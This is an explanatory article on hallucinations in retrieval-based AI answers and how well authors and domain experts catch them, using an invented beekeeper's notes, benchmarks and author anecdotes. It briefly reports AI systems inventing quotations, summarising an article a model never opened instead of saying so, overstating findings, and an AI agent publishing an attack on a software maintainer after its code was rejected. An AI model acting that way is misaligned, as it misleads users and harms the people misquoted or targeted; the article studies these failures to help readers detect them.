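# Checking AI answers drawn from your own notes: how well authors and experts catch hallucinations

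## How an answer is built from notes, and how it goes wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds passages in a collection of documents, then a language model writes an answer from them. Companies use it on manuals and contracts, and individuals use it on their own notes, diaries and drafts, so they can ask a question about years of writing and get a paragraph instead of a list of files. The answer is called grounded, meaning that it is supposed to be based on a given set of documents.

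Grounded answers sometimes contain hallucinations, which are claims that the documents contradict or do not support. Hallucinations are written as fluently as the rest of the answer, so readers have to look for them. People who wrote the notes may well find more of them than strangers do, and people who know the subject may find more than those who don't. Few studies have tested this by comparing authors with other readers, and their results are hard to interpret without some idea of how the errors arise.

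### From notes to an answer

Take an invented beekeeper whose notes include these four entries:

- April 2024: "Hive 2 weak after the winter. Fed syrup from the 10th. Stronger by the end of the month, maybe the syrup, maybe the weather."
- August 2024: "Hive 3, mite count nine." Then a long paragraph about the queen. Then: "Put thymol strips in. Two weeks later the count was down to two."
- September 2024: "Marta thinks thymol does nothing once the nights turn cold. Not sure I agree."
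- February 2025: "Hive 2 dead. Plenty of food left. No idea why."

Thymol is a compound from thyme oil that beekeepers use against mites. She asks her software what happened to hive 2 and whether she ever treated it for mites. The correct answer is that she fed the hive in April, it was dead by February, and her notes contain no record of a mite treatment for it.

*RAGTrace* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. Indexing, which happens before she asks anything, begins with converting the notes to plain text and cutting them into passages, or "chunks", because a language model can take in only so much text at once. A passage can lose its context when the notes are cut. If the cut in the August entry falls after the paragraph about the queen, the next passage begins with the thymol strips, and nothing in it identifies the hive. Some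 systems let neighbouring passages overlap or attach the note's title to each one, which helps if the missing words are nearby or in the title.

An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of usually hundreds of numbers or more. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the beekeeper asks her question, the software turns it into a vector too and scores every passage by how close its vector is to the question's. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For vectors of length one, this means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. With only two numbers per vector, a question at (0.6, 0.8) and a passage about mites at (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while a passage about honey jars at (1, 0) scores 0.6. The software ranks the passages and keeps the best K, where K is a number the designer chose, say five.

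Retrieval can miss the right note in several ways. If the beekeeper spent that spring calling hive 2 "the grumpy lot", the embedding model cannot connect the nickname to the number. If eight notes bear on her question and K is five, three never reach the language model. A later note that corrects an earlier one may also rank below it. The answer looks the same whether or not the set of passages is complete.

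In the generation step, the software joins the retrieved passages to the question and sends both to the language model. Suppose it retrieved both entries on hive 2, along with the thymol passage that lost its hive number. The model might write that she fed hive 2 in April and treated it with thymol in August, that the mite count fell to two, and that the colony died in February anyway. Almost every phrase matches something in her notes, but the model has merged the records of two hives into one. Systems that answer from several sources are prone to such errors. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a research survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), describes question-answering systems that search outside sources as highly susceptible to hallucination, since the sources may repeat, complete or contradict one another.

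The model can also fill a gap in the notes with something it learned in training. Cheng and colleagues note that, depending on the task, a model may rely only on the retrieved text or mix in what it already knows. Many beekeepers treat their hives with oxalic acid in midwinter, so an answer about this beekeeper's winter might include a December oxalic acid treatment that her notes don't mention.

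When an answer is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the software failed to find the right passage or the model misread a passage it had. Cheng and colleagues interviewed four language-model researchers and eight specialists in other fields who often used such models, and the interviewees struggled to tell these errors apart. Six of seven specialists had no clear idea how RAG retrieves passages. The type of error matters because rewording the question may bring back a missing note, but a reader can catch a misreading only by opening the passage.

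A few dozen notes would fit in full into a current model's input, and some tools skip the search and include them all. This avoids missing notes and badly cut passages, but the model can still merge two entries or add a treatment that never happened.

### Fabrication, distortion and omission

Fabrications and distortions both count as hallucinations. A fabrication is a claim, quotation or reference with no basis in the documents, like the oxalic acid in December. A distortion starts from something in the documents but changes its meaning, strength, scope, date, cause or speaker. "Syrup revived hive 2" is a distortion because the beekeeper wrote "maybe" and gave two possible causes. So is "you found that thymol stops working in cold weather", which turns Marta's opinion into the beekeeper's own finding.

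An omission is something left out of an answer whose absence misleads the reader. It is not a hallucination, because every sentence in the answer may be correct. If the beekeeper asks whether thymol works, and the answer gives the fall from nine mites to two without mentioning that she tried it once, on one hive, she will be more confident than her notes justify. Newer models are not always better at avoiding omissions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one question-answering test and was more likely to omit key facts, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), an article by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models. Broadcasters who audit AI answers about their own news use a longer list of error types, but fabrication, distortion and omission cover most of what can go wrong in answers drawn from notes.

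Researchers often divide hallucinations differently. Alansari and Luqman call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it adds something the source cannot confirm. In their example of an extrinsic hallucination, an answer correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which may well be true but isn't in the source. Fabrications are mostly extrinsic, while distortions can be either. The claim that the beekeeper treated hive 3 in April is intrinsic because it contradicts her notes, whereas "syrup revived hive 2" is extrinsic because it claims more than her notes support.

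Slight changes in wording can distort a source. Uwe Peters of Utrecht University and Benjamin Chin-Yee of Western University and the University of Cambridge (2025) asked ten language models to summarise abstracts and articles from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet*, and collected 4,900 summaries over a year. Six of the ten models systematically exaggerated the original claims, according to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*. A typical change was from a treatment that "was effective in this study" to one that "is effective", which turns a finding about one group of patients into a general claim about the treatment. On the same texts, the models were nearly five times as likely as human writers to produce broad generalisations.

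When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models to avoid inaccuracies, overgeneralised conclusions became nearly twice as common. The models they tested, including ChatGPT-4o, are now well out of date, so their worst figure, inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases, is not a reliable estimate of the rate in 2026. The study is still the clearest demonstration that a small change in wording can change a sentence's meaning. Someone looking for invented facts could miss the overgeneralisation in "the treatment is effective", even after reading it several times.

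All of this concerns faithfulness, which is agreement with the source documents, rather than factual accuracy, which is agreement with the world. Suppose the beekeeper once wrote that a worker bee takes 24 days to develop from egg to adult. The real figure is 21; she had mixed up workers and drones. An answer that repeats her figure is faithful but false. An answer of 21 days would help her more, but by the definition used here it contains a hallucination because it disagrees with her notes. A bee specialist without the notes would object to 24, while a proofreader who had the notes but knew nothing about bees would object to 21. Any count of the errors that readers catch therefore depends on which standard the researchers used.

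### How often current models do it

The newest figures for models working from supplied documents come from legal work. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* covers 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, supplied the tasks. In a sample task, the model gets a set of contracts and an internal memo from a company up for sale, and has to report which contracts restrict a change of owner. The benchmark checks every finished document against the task's source files. A hallucination is "material" if it would mislead a reader on a point of substance, and a single material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero. The table gives results for six models, each at its highest listed effort setting where there was a choice.

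| Model | Material hallucinations per task | Share of grading criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.05 | 91.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.06 | 93.8% |
| Qwen4 Max (Alibaba) | 0.36 | 91.2% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 0.74 | 92.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 0.75 | 91.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 1.68 | 96.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra thus produced about one material hallucination in every 17 tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 about three in every four tasks, and Muse Spark 1.3 more than three in every two. Small gaps mean little. Astra's figure was 0.03 at a lower effort setting, and the difference between 0.03 and 0.06 is three or four hallucinations over the full 120 tasks. The gap between OpenAI's models and the rest is large enough to matter. Muse Spark 1.3, in the last row, met a larger share of the grading criteria than any other system in the top fifteen but also hallucinated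 the most, so how thorough a report looks is evidently a poor guide to how faithful it is.

These counts are per task, and a long legal report contains far more claims that could be wrong than a three-sentence answer about a beehive. But private notes are often terser and more cryptic than contracts, and nobody seems to have measured the leading 2026 models on such notes.

Vectara, a company that sells software for RAG, instead reports the share of summaries that contain a hallucination. It asks each model to summarise more than 7,700 articles using only the information in the passage. A detection program then scores each summary between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that the limits of such programs led the company to develop a second method. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite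 had the lowest rate, at 3.3%, while the more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. Newer models have since replaced both. Hallucinations were more common in summaries of long articles than of short ones, and in summaries of difficult text, such as a technical manual, than of simple news. This pattern may well hold for newer models too.

Much higher figures also circulate, but they come from tests that give the model no documents. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis put the hallucination rate of GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and that of GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%, both at maximum effort. The test has 3,000 private questions with open answers. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it among the tests in which models may not use tools, so a model has to answer from what it retained in training. The firm tests this because, according to its *AA-Omniscience* (2025), even a model with a search engine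 has to know enough to search for the right thing.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 59% of Astra's answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 24 wrongly and declines the other 16, its hallucination rate is 24 ÷ 40, or 60%, though only 24% of the questions got a wrong answer. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it should decline to answer, and it varies widely between models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. The rate can also change quickly from one model to the next. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for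 GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test.

GPT-6.2 Astra can have a rate of 59% on one test and 0.06 hallucinations per task on the other because the tests measure different things. The test without documents measures factual accuracy, and only on questions that the model failed to answer correctly. The legal test measures faithfulness to a folder of files that the model can read, and its headline figure leaves out minor slips. The legal test is much closer to the situation of someone with a collection of notes. The tendency to guess may still matter when the notes don't contain the answer, because a model asked about a treatment that the beekeeper never recorded is rather like a model with no documents. Astra's low count on the legal tasks suggests that access to the files, and a task built around them, can limit that tendency. It is less certain whether the same holds for a casual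 question about a patchy diary.

### Describing a reader who checks

Two numbers describe how well a reader finds errors. The detection rate is the share of wrong claims the reader flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct claims the reader flags. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, four of them wrong, and a reader flags three of the wrong claims and two of the correct ones. The detection rate is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%, and the false alarm rate is 2 ÷ 16, or 12.5%.

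Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone. A reader who flags every sentence catches every error, but the flags are useless. As models improve and errors become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags, and a suspicious reader spends more of their time on correct sentences. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a reader has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. That reader flags 18 wrong claims and 98 correct ones, so about five in six flags are mistaken.

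To calculate either rate, researchers have to know which claims are wrong. They can have someone check each claim against the source beforehand, or they can plant errors in the text and count who notices them. Planted errors make counting easy, but they may be more obvious than the errors models make on their own, particularly if the real ones are as small as a change of tense.

How the reader checks the answer also matters. A reader can check a claim from memory, by judging whether it fits what they remember, or against the source, by opening the passage and comparing it with the claim. The beekeeper may know at once that she never used oxalic acid, but she would probably have to look at her notes to be sure whether she wrote "maybe the syrup" or "the syrup". Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, may lead a reader to do neither.

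Readers also differ in what they already know. An author is a reader who wrote the source that the answer draws on. The beekeeper knows, or once knew, what her entries say, and she also knows things she never wrote down, such as which hive she was standing beside when she put the strips in. That extra knowledge can mislead her if the question is strictly about the notes, because a claim may match her memory without being supported by her notes.

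A domain expert knows the subject but did not necessarily write the source. Another beekeeper could see that 24 days is wrong for a worker bee, but might not question an oxalic acid treatment in December, because that is ordinary practice. The same person is often both author and domain expert, so researchers who find that authors do well have to work out whether knowledge of the source or of the subject was responsible.

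A trained checker is practised in comparing texts with sources but has no special knowledge of the subject. Such a person knows to check whether an answer has dropped a "maybe" or credited an opinion to the wrong person. A lay reader has neither the subject knowledge nor the practice, but can still compare an answer with the notes line by line. If the notes aren't available, the lay reader has little to go on except whether the answer sounds right.

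## One author checks an answer drawn from their own notes

An author's memory of the notes, and of things that never went into them, helps with some errors and is useless against others. In the following constructed example, the notes, the question and the answer are all invented. Five of the beekeeper's notes concern the winter:

- October 2022: "Syrup for hives 1 to 3, two parts water to one of sugar. Hive 4 strong, left it alone. Wrapped hive 1 in roofing felt."
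- March 2023: "Hive 1 strong. Could be the felt, but it was a mild winter. Hive 4 starved."
- October 2023: "Club talk. Speaker says a strong colony never needs feeding in autumn. Rubbish. Hive 4 was my strongest."
- November 2023: "Mouse guard on hive 2. Small colonies aren't worth carrying through the winter."
- February 2024: "Fondant on hive 3. Tried the felt on it this year and it's dripping wet under the lid. Felt off."

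Fondant is a stiff sugar paste that beekeepers give to hungry colonies in cold weather. Since writing these notes, the beekeeper has brought two small colonies through the winter and changed her mind about them, but she never wrote that down.

She asks her software what she has learned about getting hives through the winter, and gets this answer:

> In November 2023 you put a mouse guard on hive 2, and in February 2024 you gave it fondant. Your autumn syrup is two parts water to one part sugar, though a strong colony does not need feeding in autumn. Wrapping hive 1 in roofing felt brought it through the winter strong. You do not think small colonies are worth carrying through the winter. Bees keep warm in winter by clustering. As you once put it, "winter is won in September".

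A current model would rarely make so many mistakes in one short answer. The table lists the eight claims in order, then something the answer leaves out.

| Claim | What is wrong with it | How she would probably find out |
|---|---|---|
| Hive 2 got a mouse guard | Nothing | The note confirms it |
| Hive 2 got fondant | The model merged two notes; the fondant went to hive 3 | By opening the note |
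| Autumn syrup is two parts water to one of sugar | It matches the note, but the note is wrong: the usual autumn recipe is two parts sugar to one of water | Probably not at all |
| A strong colony needs no autumn feeding | This was the speaker's view, and she rejected it | From memory |
| Felt brought hive 1 through the winter | Her "could be" is gone, and so is the mild winter | By opening the note |
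| Small colonies aren't worth keeping | She no longer thinks so | From memory, and in no other way |
| Bees cluster to keep warm | It is true, but it isn't in her notes | By looking for it in the notes, if she thinks to |
| "Winter is won in September" | She never wrote it | By searching for the words |
| (Left out) The felt made hive 3 wet | The answer makes felt look better than her notes do | By searching for other notes about felt |

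### What memory catches and what it misses

The claim about strong colonies would probably annoy her at once. She left her strongest hive unfed, it starved, and she wrote "Rubbish" when a speaker recommended doing the same. People tend to remember events like these. In *If My Memory Serves Me Well*, the psychologist Gert Storms (2024) tested himself on 2,691 notes from 24 years of his diary, which he had never reread. He was more likely to remember striking, emotional or pleasant events, and the best predictor of whether he remembered an event was how often he had gone back over it since.

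Even so, he remembered less than two thirds of the events. He dated only 2% of them correctly and was off by about a year and a half on average. Storms is one person, and someone who often rereads their notes would presumably do better. But the beekeeper has little reason to review which hive got fondant in which February, so she would probably accept the merged claim about hive 2. She could also have forgotten the wet lid on hive 3, since it took her a minute to deal with and killed no bees.

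People often use software that answers questions from their notes to recover things they have forgotten, and those are the answers they are least able to check from memory. Atomic Object's *Teach Your Notes to Talk Back* describes a tool that a developer built to answer questions from a large collection of linked personal notes. The tool retrieves up to five passages for each question and lists the notes behind the answer. The developer particularly liked using it to recover the reasoning behind decisions made months earlier and forgotten connections between notes.

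In the example, the author's advantage over everyone else is clearest on the claim about small colonies. A careful stranger with all five notes would accept it, or at most ask for a date, because only the beekeeper knows that she has changed her mind. Her knowledge is a disadvantage when she checks the claim about clustering. She knows that it is true, so she has no reason to wonder whether she ever wrote it down.

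If she believes that autumn syrup should be mostly water, the wrong answer will match both her note and her memory. Another beekeeper would be more likely to object. If she knew the right recipe but wrote the proportions the wrong way round, she might notice the mistake, although people often miss mistakes in text they know well.

The invented quotation is hard to judge from memory because it is a line the beekeeper might have liked to write. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) studies how well people remember which of their texts they made with AI. The earlier research it reviews found that people usually recognise things they produced better than things they only read, though they overestimate their ability to identify where a text came from. When their own material closely resembles someone else's, however, having produced some of it can make them worse at telling the two apart. The beekeeper would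 therefore find a clumsy fabrication easier to reject than one in her own style.

Steven Rosenbaum has acknowledged that *The Future of Truth*, his 2026 book about AI and reality, contains numerous quotations that AI had made up or misattributed. Two of the people he misquoted differed in how sure they were that they hadn't said the words. One passage credited the technology journalist Kara Swisher with a comparison between language models and mirrors. Swisher replied that she "never said that", according to FlowingData's *Book about Future of Truth contains generated quotes* (2026). Another person told The New York Times (2026) that the words would have been acceptable as a description of their work without the quotation marks, but added: "I just have never, to my knowledge, used that phrase." Someone who agrees with a quotation's content and has only a feeling about its wording can settle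 whether they said it only by searching.

### Authors who found errors in accounts of their own work

In May 2024 Nilay Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, gave ChatGPT the web address of one of his own articles and asked for a summary, which came back full of invented details. Willison explains in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* that The Verge had barred ChatGPT from its pages through robots.txt, a file that lists the automated visitors a site's owners want to keep out. ChatGPT should have replied that it couldn't open the page, but it summarized an article it had never seen. The model had no passage from the article to work from, so this was not a failure of RAG. Patel could tell that the summary was wrong because he knew the article, but someone who wanted a summary to avoid reading it would have had little reason to doubt what ChatGPT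 wrote.

In *Diabolus Ex Machina*, Amanda Guinzburg (2025) published screenshots of a similar experience. She asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to mention in a letter to an agent. It discussed the essays and quoted lines she had not written, and she came to realise that it wasn't reading the essays.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting software matplotlib, blogged about an AI agent that attacked him online after he rejected its code. In February 2026, the news site Ars Technica covered the story with what Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, called "some nice quotes" from his blog. He noticed that he had written none of them. One reader wondered whether he had edited the post after the reporters copied from it, but Shambaugh knew he hadn't.

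Shambaugh was less able to tell how the quotations had come about. He had set up his blog to block AI agents, and guessed that a chatbot had failed to open it and made something up. The reporter responsible, Benj Edwards, gave a slightly different account. Techdirt (2026) reports that he had tried to use Claude to pull quotations from the blog, but the block prevented it. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, he said he was ill and rushing, and accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the post as Shambaugh's own words. Ars Technica retracted the article.

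In all these cases a model lacked access to the text at some point, and its errors were large. Madison Williams-Hoffman, a doctoral student in chemistry, found a less obvious error in March 2025. Her paper on radioactive particles from British atomic tests in Western Australia used 51 measurements. Its publisher, Elsevier, had added AI-written questions and answers below the abstract, which gave the number as three. The model had apparently confused her methods with those of an earlier study she cited, the same kind of error as attributing hive 3's fondant to hive 2. Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025) reports that the correction took several weeks.

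Williams-Hoffman said that if a paper in her field had analysed only three samples, she would "toss it". Other chemists would presumably do the same. They would know enough to see that three measurements were far too few, but without opening the paper they would blame the study instead of the summary.

In December 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes computing research, began showing AI summaries of papers in place of the authors' abstracts. Authors objected, and the society soon made the abstracts the default again. One critic, who posts as wilbowma, checked several summaries and reported that all contained subtle inaccuracies that could easily mislead even experts familiar with the work. Michael Nelson, who sits on the board that advises the society on its digital library, writes in *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?* (2026)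 that only the author may be able to detect some errors in a summary. He also suspects authors of being unfair, arguing that once they know a machine wrote the text, they will object to its phrasing and structure even when they can find no substantive errors. If he is right, authors may have a high false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate.

The account closest to the beekeeper's situation comes from the artist and teacher Ryan Seslow, who built a RAG system on 1,160 of his own posts and pages, about 357,000 words. It runs on a laptop with a small language model. In *Building the Tesseract*, Seslow writes that the model occasionally invents a quotation and attributes it to him, even though it is working from his real writing. He tolerates this on his own machine, where another piece of software flags fabrications. For his public website, he removed the language model, so visitors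 get passages from his posts with links to the originals. Later in the post, he tells teachers that a similar system built on their course materials "cannot make things up", which contradicts his own experience.

These cases show that authors can catch errors that other readers would probably miss. They can't provide a detection rate, because an author who accepts an invented sentence won't write a blog post about it.

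### A checking procedure

The beekeeper could check her answer in five steps:

1. Before opening any note, mark every claim that seems wrong or unfamiliar.
2. Search the notes for the exact words of each quotation.
3. Open the notes behind the claims and read each note to the end.
4. Ask what is missing, and look for it with an ordinary keyword search.
5. Ask the software a question that the notes cannot answer.

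She marks the answer before opening her notes because once she has seen the note about hive 3, she can't tell whether she would have spotted the error without it. The marks also give her a rough estimate of her detection rate. Suppose she marks the claims about strong colonies and small colonies, and the quotation. She then opens her notes and finds three more problems, with the fondant, the felt and the clustering. She caught three of six from memory, or 50%. The true figure is probably lower, because the count leaves out errors she never finds.

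A search for a quotation takes seconds and doesn't depend on memory. A short, distinctive phrase such as "won in September" works better than the whole sentence, because one difference in punctuation can prevent a match. A search of Shambaugh's blog would have exposed the false quotations before Ars Technica published them.

The beekeeper needs to read each note to the end because the words that matter often come last. "Rubbish" comes after the speaker's opinion, and "it was a mild winter" comes after the mention of felt. A citation beside a claim shows her where to look, but the note may not support the claim. People interviewed by Cheng and colleagues said that models sometimes misread or ignore the passages they retrieve. Her notes are only a few lines long, which gives her an advantage over people who check answers about contracts or medical files. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Making it easier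 to verify an AI model’s responses* describes reading the long documents that a model cites as so onerous and error-prone that it may put some people off using the models.

When the answer leaves something out, she has nothing to mark or look up, so she has to think of what could be missing. The answer's praise for felt is based on one hive, which should make her wonder about the others. Searching her notes for "felt" finds the note about the wet lid. An ordinary search is better for this than asking the same software a second question, because the software may miss that note again. But the search will also miss any note where she used a different word for felt.

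The unanswerable question tests whether the model will say that the notes contain no answer. Vanna Winland, who writes about AI agents, tried this on a tool built from 16 of her own blog posts. In *I Built a RAG Tool Over My Own Writing*, she describes asking what Winland thinks about quantum computing, a subject the posts don't cover. Claude and a small free model, Llama 3.1, both declined to answer. A question closer to the notes would be a harder test. For example, the beekeeper might ask how much fondant hive 3 ate. She recorded giving it fondant but not the amount, so a model inclined to guess could base an amount on that record.

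All this checking takes time, and Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that it can use up the hours that the tools save. The article also cites a March 2026 paper, which found that service workers fail to check AI-written material mainly because nobody is paying attention to the errors. The beekeeper could sensibly mark claims and search for quotations every time, and keep the slower steps for answers she means to act on or publish.

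### Quotations that the model does not write

Software can make one of these steps unnecessary. Matt Yeung, who works at Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, proposed a technique called deterministic quoting, in which the language model chooses what to quote and ordinary software copies it. Yeung, in *Deterministic Quoting*, describes a simple version that adds a few steps to a normal RAG system:

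1. The software gives every passage a unique label.
2. It sends the retrieved passages to the model with their labels, and instructs the model to put the label on anything it quotes.
3. When the answer comes back, the software throws away the model's version of each quotation and keeps only the label.
4. It looks up the label in the original collection and inserts the stored passage, which appears on a coloured background.
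5. If no passage has that label, the model has invented it, and the software treats the quotation as invalid.

The text on the coloured background does not pass through the model, so the model cannot alter it. "Winter is won in September" could not appear there, because no passage in the beekeeper's notes contains it. She would also find some distortions more easily. If "Could be the felt, but it was a mild winter" appeared next to the claim that felt brought hive 1 through the winter, she could see the difference without opening anything.

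Yeung compared the technique with a standard system on 60 queries, using a version of ChatGPT that is now long out of date. None of the text on the coloured background was hallucinated. Hallucinations elsewhere in the answers fell from 12% to 2% (from about seven to one), and the share of queries answered rose from 83% to 88% (about three more queries). Yeung had aimed only to avoid making the rest of the answer worse, and he calls the results preliminary. The guarantee for the quotations doesn't depend on these results, because it follows from how the software works.

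The guarantee covers only the wording of the quotations. The model still writes the commentary around them, where it can drop a "maybe" or say that hive 2 got fondant that went to another hive. It can also choose the wrong passage. Willison (2024), in *Deterministic Quoting*, welcomed the technique as a useful improvement but warned that a model may still pick misleading quotations. In the beekeeper's notes, for example, "a strong colony never needs feeding in autumn" is followed by "Rubbish", so quoting only the first part would be accurate but misleading. Yeung's simple version reduces this danger by displaying whole passages and trying to cut them where a reader would expect a break. *Build Hallucination-Free RAG with Verbatim* (2025) presents a later system in which the model selects exact stretches of text instead of writing an answer. It advertises "zero hallucinations", which is fair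 if it means no invented words, but the model can still leave out a sentence that rejects the one it quotes.

### How many errors remain after checking

The value of a check depends heavily on the reader's detection rate. Suppose that 10 of 100 claims are wrong and that the reader has a false alarm rate of 5%. The reader wrongly flags 4.5 of the 90 correct claims on average and accepts the other 85.5. With a detection rate of 80%, two wrong claims also get through, so 2 ÷ 87.5, or about 2.3%, of the accepted claims are wrong. With a detection rate of 50%, five get through, and the share is 5 ÷ 90.5, or about 5.5%. In general,

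share of accepted claims that are wrong = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the share of claims that are wrong before checking, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate.

A reader who catches half the errors thus cuts the error rate from 10% to 5.5%, which still leaves about one accepted claim in 18 wrong. The remaining errors are also unlikely to be representative of the original ones. Suppose that five of the ten wrong claims are fabrications, of which the reader catches 90%, and five are distortions, of which the reader catches 30%. The reader catches 60% of the errors overall, but on average 0.5 fabrications and 3.5 distortions remain, so seven in eight of the remaining errors are distortions. An author who checks only from memory may conclude that the software never invents anything, and never learn how often it leaves out a qualification such as "maybe".

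The other calculation concerns an author who checks a batch of claims and finds nothing wrong. Suppose the beekeeper reads 60 claims and notices no errors. If each claim independently had a probability q of containing an error that she would notice, the chance of a clean run would be (1 − q)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

so she can say with 95% confidence that the rate of noticeable errors is below about 5%. If the rate were any higher, a clean run of 60 would happen less than one time in 20. A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of claims. By that rule, bringing the limit down to 1% would take about 300 claims without a noticed error.

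The limit applies only to errors she would notice. If she misses half of all errors, a 5% rate of noticeable errors means a true error rate of 10%, so her clean run is compatible with almost one claim in ten being wrong. Checking the claims against her notes would help her catch more errors, but it would still miss mistakes already in the notes.

The calculation also assumes that the claims are independent, but claims from the same answer are not, because one wrongly retrieved note may spoil several of them. Sixty claims might come from only eight answers, and eight good answers in a row would show, with the same confidence, only that the rate of bad answers is below about 31%. Tests on a handful of questions show even less. Winland's two models both declined the question about quantum computing, but even if those counted as two independent trials, they would be compatible with a failure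 rate as high as 78%.

### From familiar notes to unfamiliar ones

People seldom use these tools only on their own writing. An author who has tested one on familiar notes may then ask it about a colleague's notes or papers from another field, and has to decide how well that test applies there. The novelist Michael Crichton thought that people handle a similar decision badly with newspapers. In a 2002 talk, *Why Speculate?*, he described reading an article on a subject you know well, finding it full of errors, sometimes with cause and effect reversed, and then turning the page and reading about foreign affairs as though the rest of the paper were more reliable. He called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had once discussed it.

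Nelson suspects that the same thing happens with AI summaries, and that researchers find them appalling on their own work but useful on everyone else's. When he tried AI summaries of a biology preprint, he found them more accessible than the authors' abstract. But when he asked himself whether they were good, he could only write "I guess so", because he knew nothing about the subject and couldn't judge them.

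Neither man offers much evidence. Crichton said at the start of his talk that he would make assertions without factual support, and Nelson calls his observations anecdotal. The behaviour may also be partly reasonable, because an outsider who wants the gist of a biology paper can accept simplifications that its authors would object to. But an outsider would also have wrongly believed that Williams-Hoffman took three measurements.

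Crichton's argument is in one respect stronger for AI than for newspapers. Different reporters cover physics and foreign affairs, so mistakes in a physics article are limited evidence about an article on foreign affairs. The beekeeper's software uses the same model and search method on every collection of notes. If it merges two of her notes, she has good reason to expect it to merge two of Marta's.

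A good result is harder to apply to Marta's case. Her notes may be longer or more technical, and Vectara found that models hallucinate more on such texts. They may also be full of private abbreviations, which led to poor answers for the developer at Atomic Object. The questions may differ too. People testing a tool tend to ask about things they already know, which may be in a single clear note. Later they ask questions that draw on many notes.

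The reader's detection rate also changes. Suppose the software gets 10% of claims wrong on both collections and the beekeeper's false alarm rate stays at 5%. On her own notes she catches 80% of the errors, so 2.3% of what she accepts is wrong. On Marta's notes, where she can judge only by plausibility, she might catch 10%, so about 9.5% of what she accepts is wrong, roughly four times the share for her own notes. If she judges the software by how rarely its answers have misled her, she is giving it credit for her own corrections.

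She therefore learns the most from a test on her own notes when Marta's notes are similar in length, style and difficulty, when she asks similar questions about both, and when she has checked the answers about her own notes against the notes themselves instead of from memory. Otherwise she would learn more by checking a few dozen claims from answers about Marta's notes against those notes, or by asking Marta to read the answers.

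## Nine fiction writers judge summaries of their own unpublished stories

For *Reading Subtext* (2024), Subbiah, Zhang and two other computer scientists at Columbia University asked fiction writers to judge language models' summaries of their own unpublished stories. The researchers used unpublished stories so that no model could have seen them in training, and asked the writers because they knew the stories well enough to judge a summary quickly.

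The researchers found nine writers through the mailing lists of creative writing programmes, posts on X and direct emails. Eight had a writing degree and seven had published before. Four of them submitted five stories each and the other five submitted one each, for a total of 25. The researchers paid $50 for each story and its evaluation.

The researchers then asked three models, GPT-4 (November 2023 version), Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, to summarise each story in about 400 words with some analysis. Claude's summaries averaged 373 words, while those of GPT-4 and Llama 2 ran to about 500. GPT-4 and Claude could process a whole story at once, but for Llama 2 the researchers had to split the longer stories into parts, have the model summarise each part, and then have it summarise the summaries. Claude refused to summarise two stories, one about a shooting and one involving sex and robbery, which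 left 73 summaries.

The writers rated each summary of their own stories from 1 to 4 on faithfulness, coverage of the plot, coherence and analysis. A 4 for faithfulness meant that everything was correct, and a 3 meant that the summary was mostly accurate but some details weren't clear. The writers could then do an optional task, highlighting each passage they considered an error and choosing a category for it. Seven of the nine took part, covering 69 of a possible 75 summaries.

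### What the writers found

The writers gave the top rating for faithfulness to 11 of GPT-4's summaries (44%), seven of Claude's (30%) and two of Llama 2's (8%). On average, all three models scored lower on faithfulness than on any other measure. The table shows how many errors the writers marked.

| Type of error | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a character did | 5 | 6 | 28 | 39 |
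| What a character felt or thought | 5 | 8 | 10 | 23 |
| Who or what a character is | 2 | 1 | 15 | 18 |
| Why something happened | 2 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| Time, place or story world | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Unsupported analysis | 18 | 16 | 70 | 104 |
| Vague or insignificant detail | 19 | 21 | 38 | 78 |
| Poor coherence | 18 | 24 | 24 | 66 |

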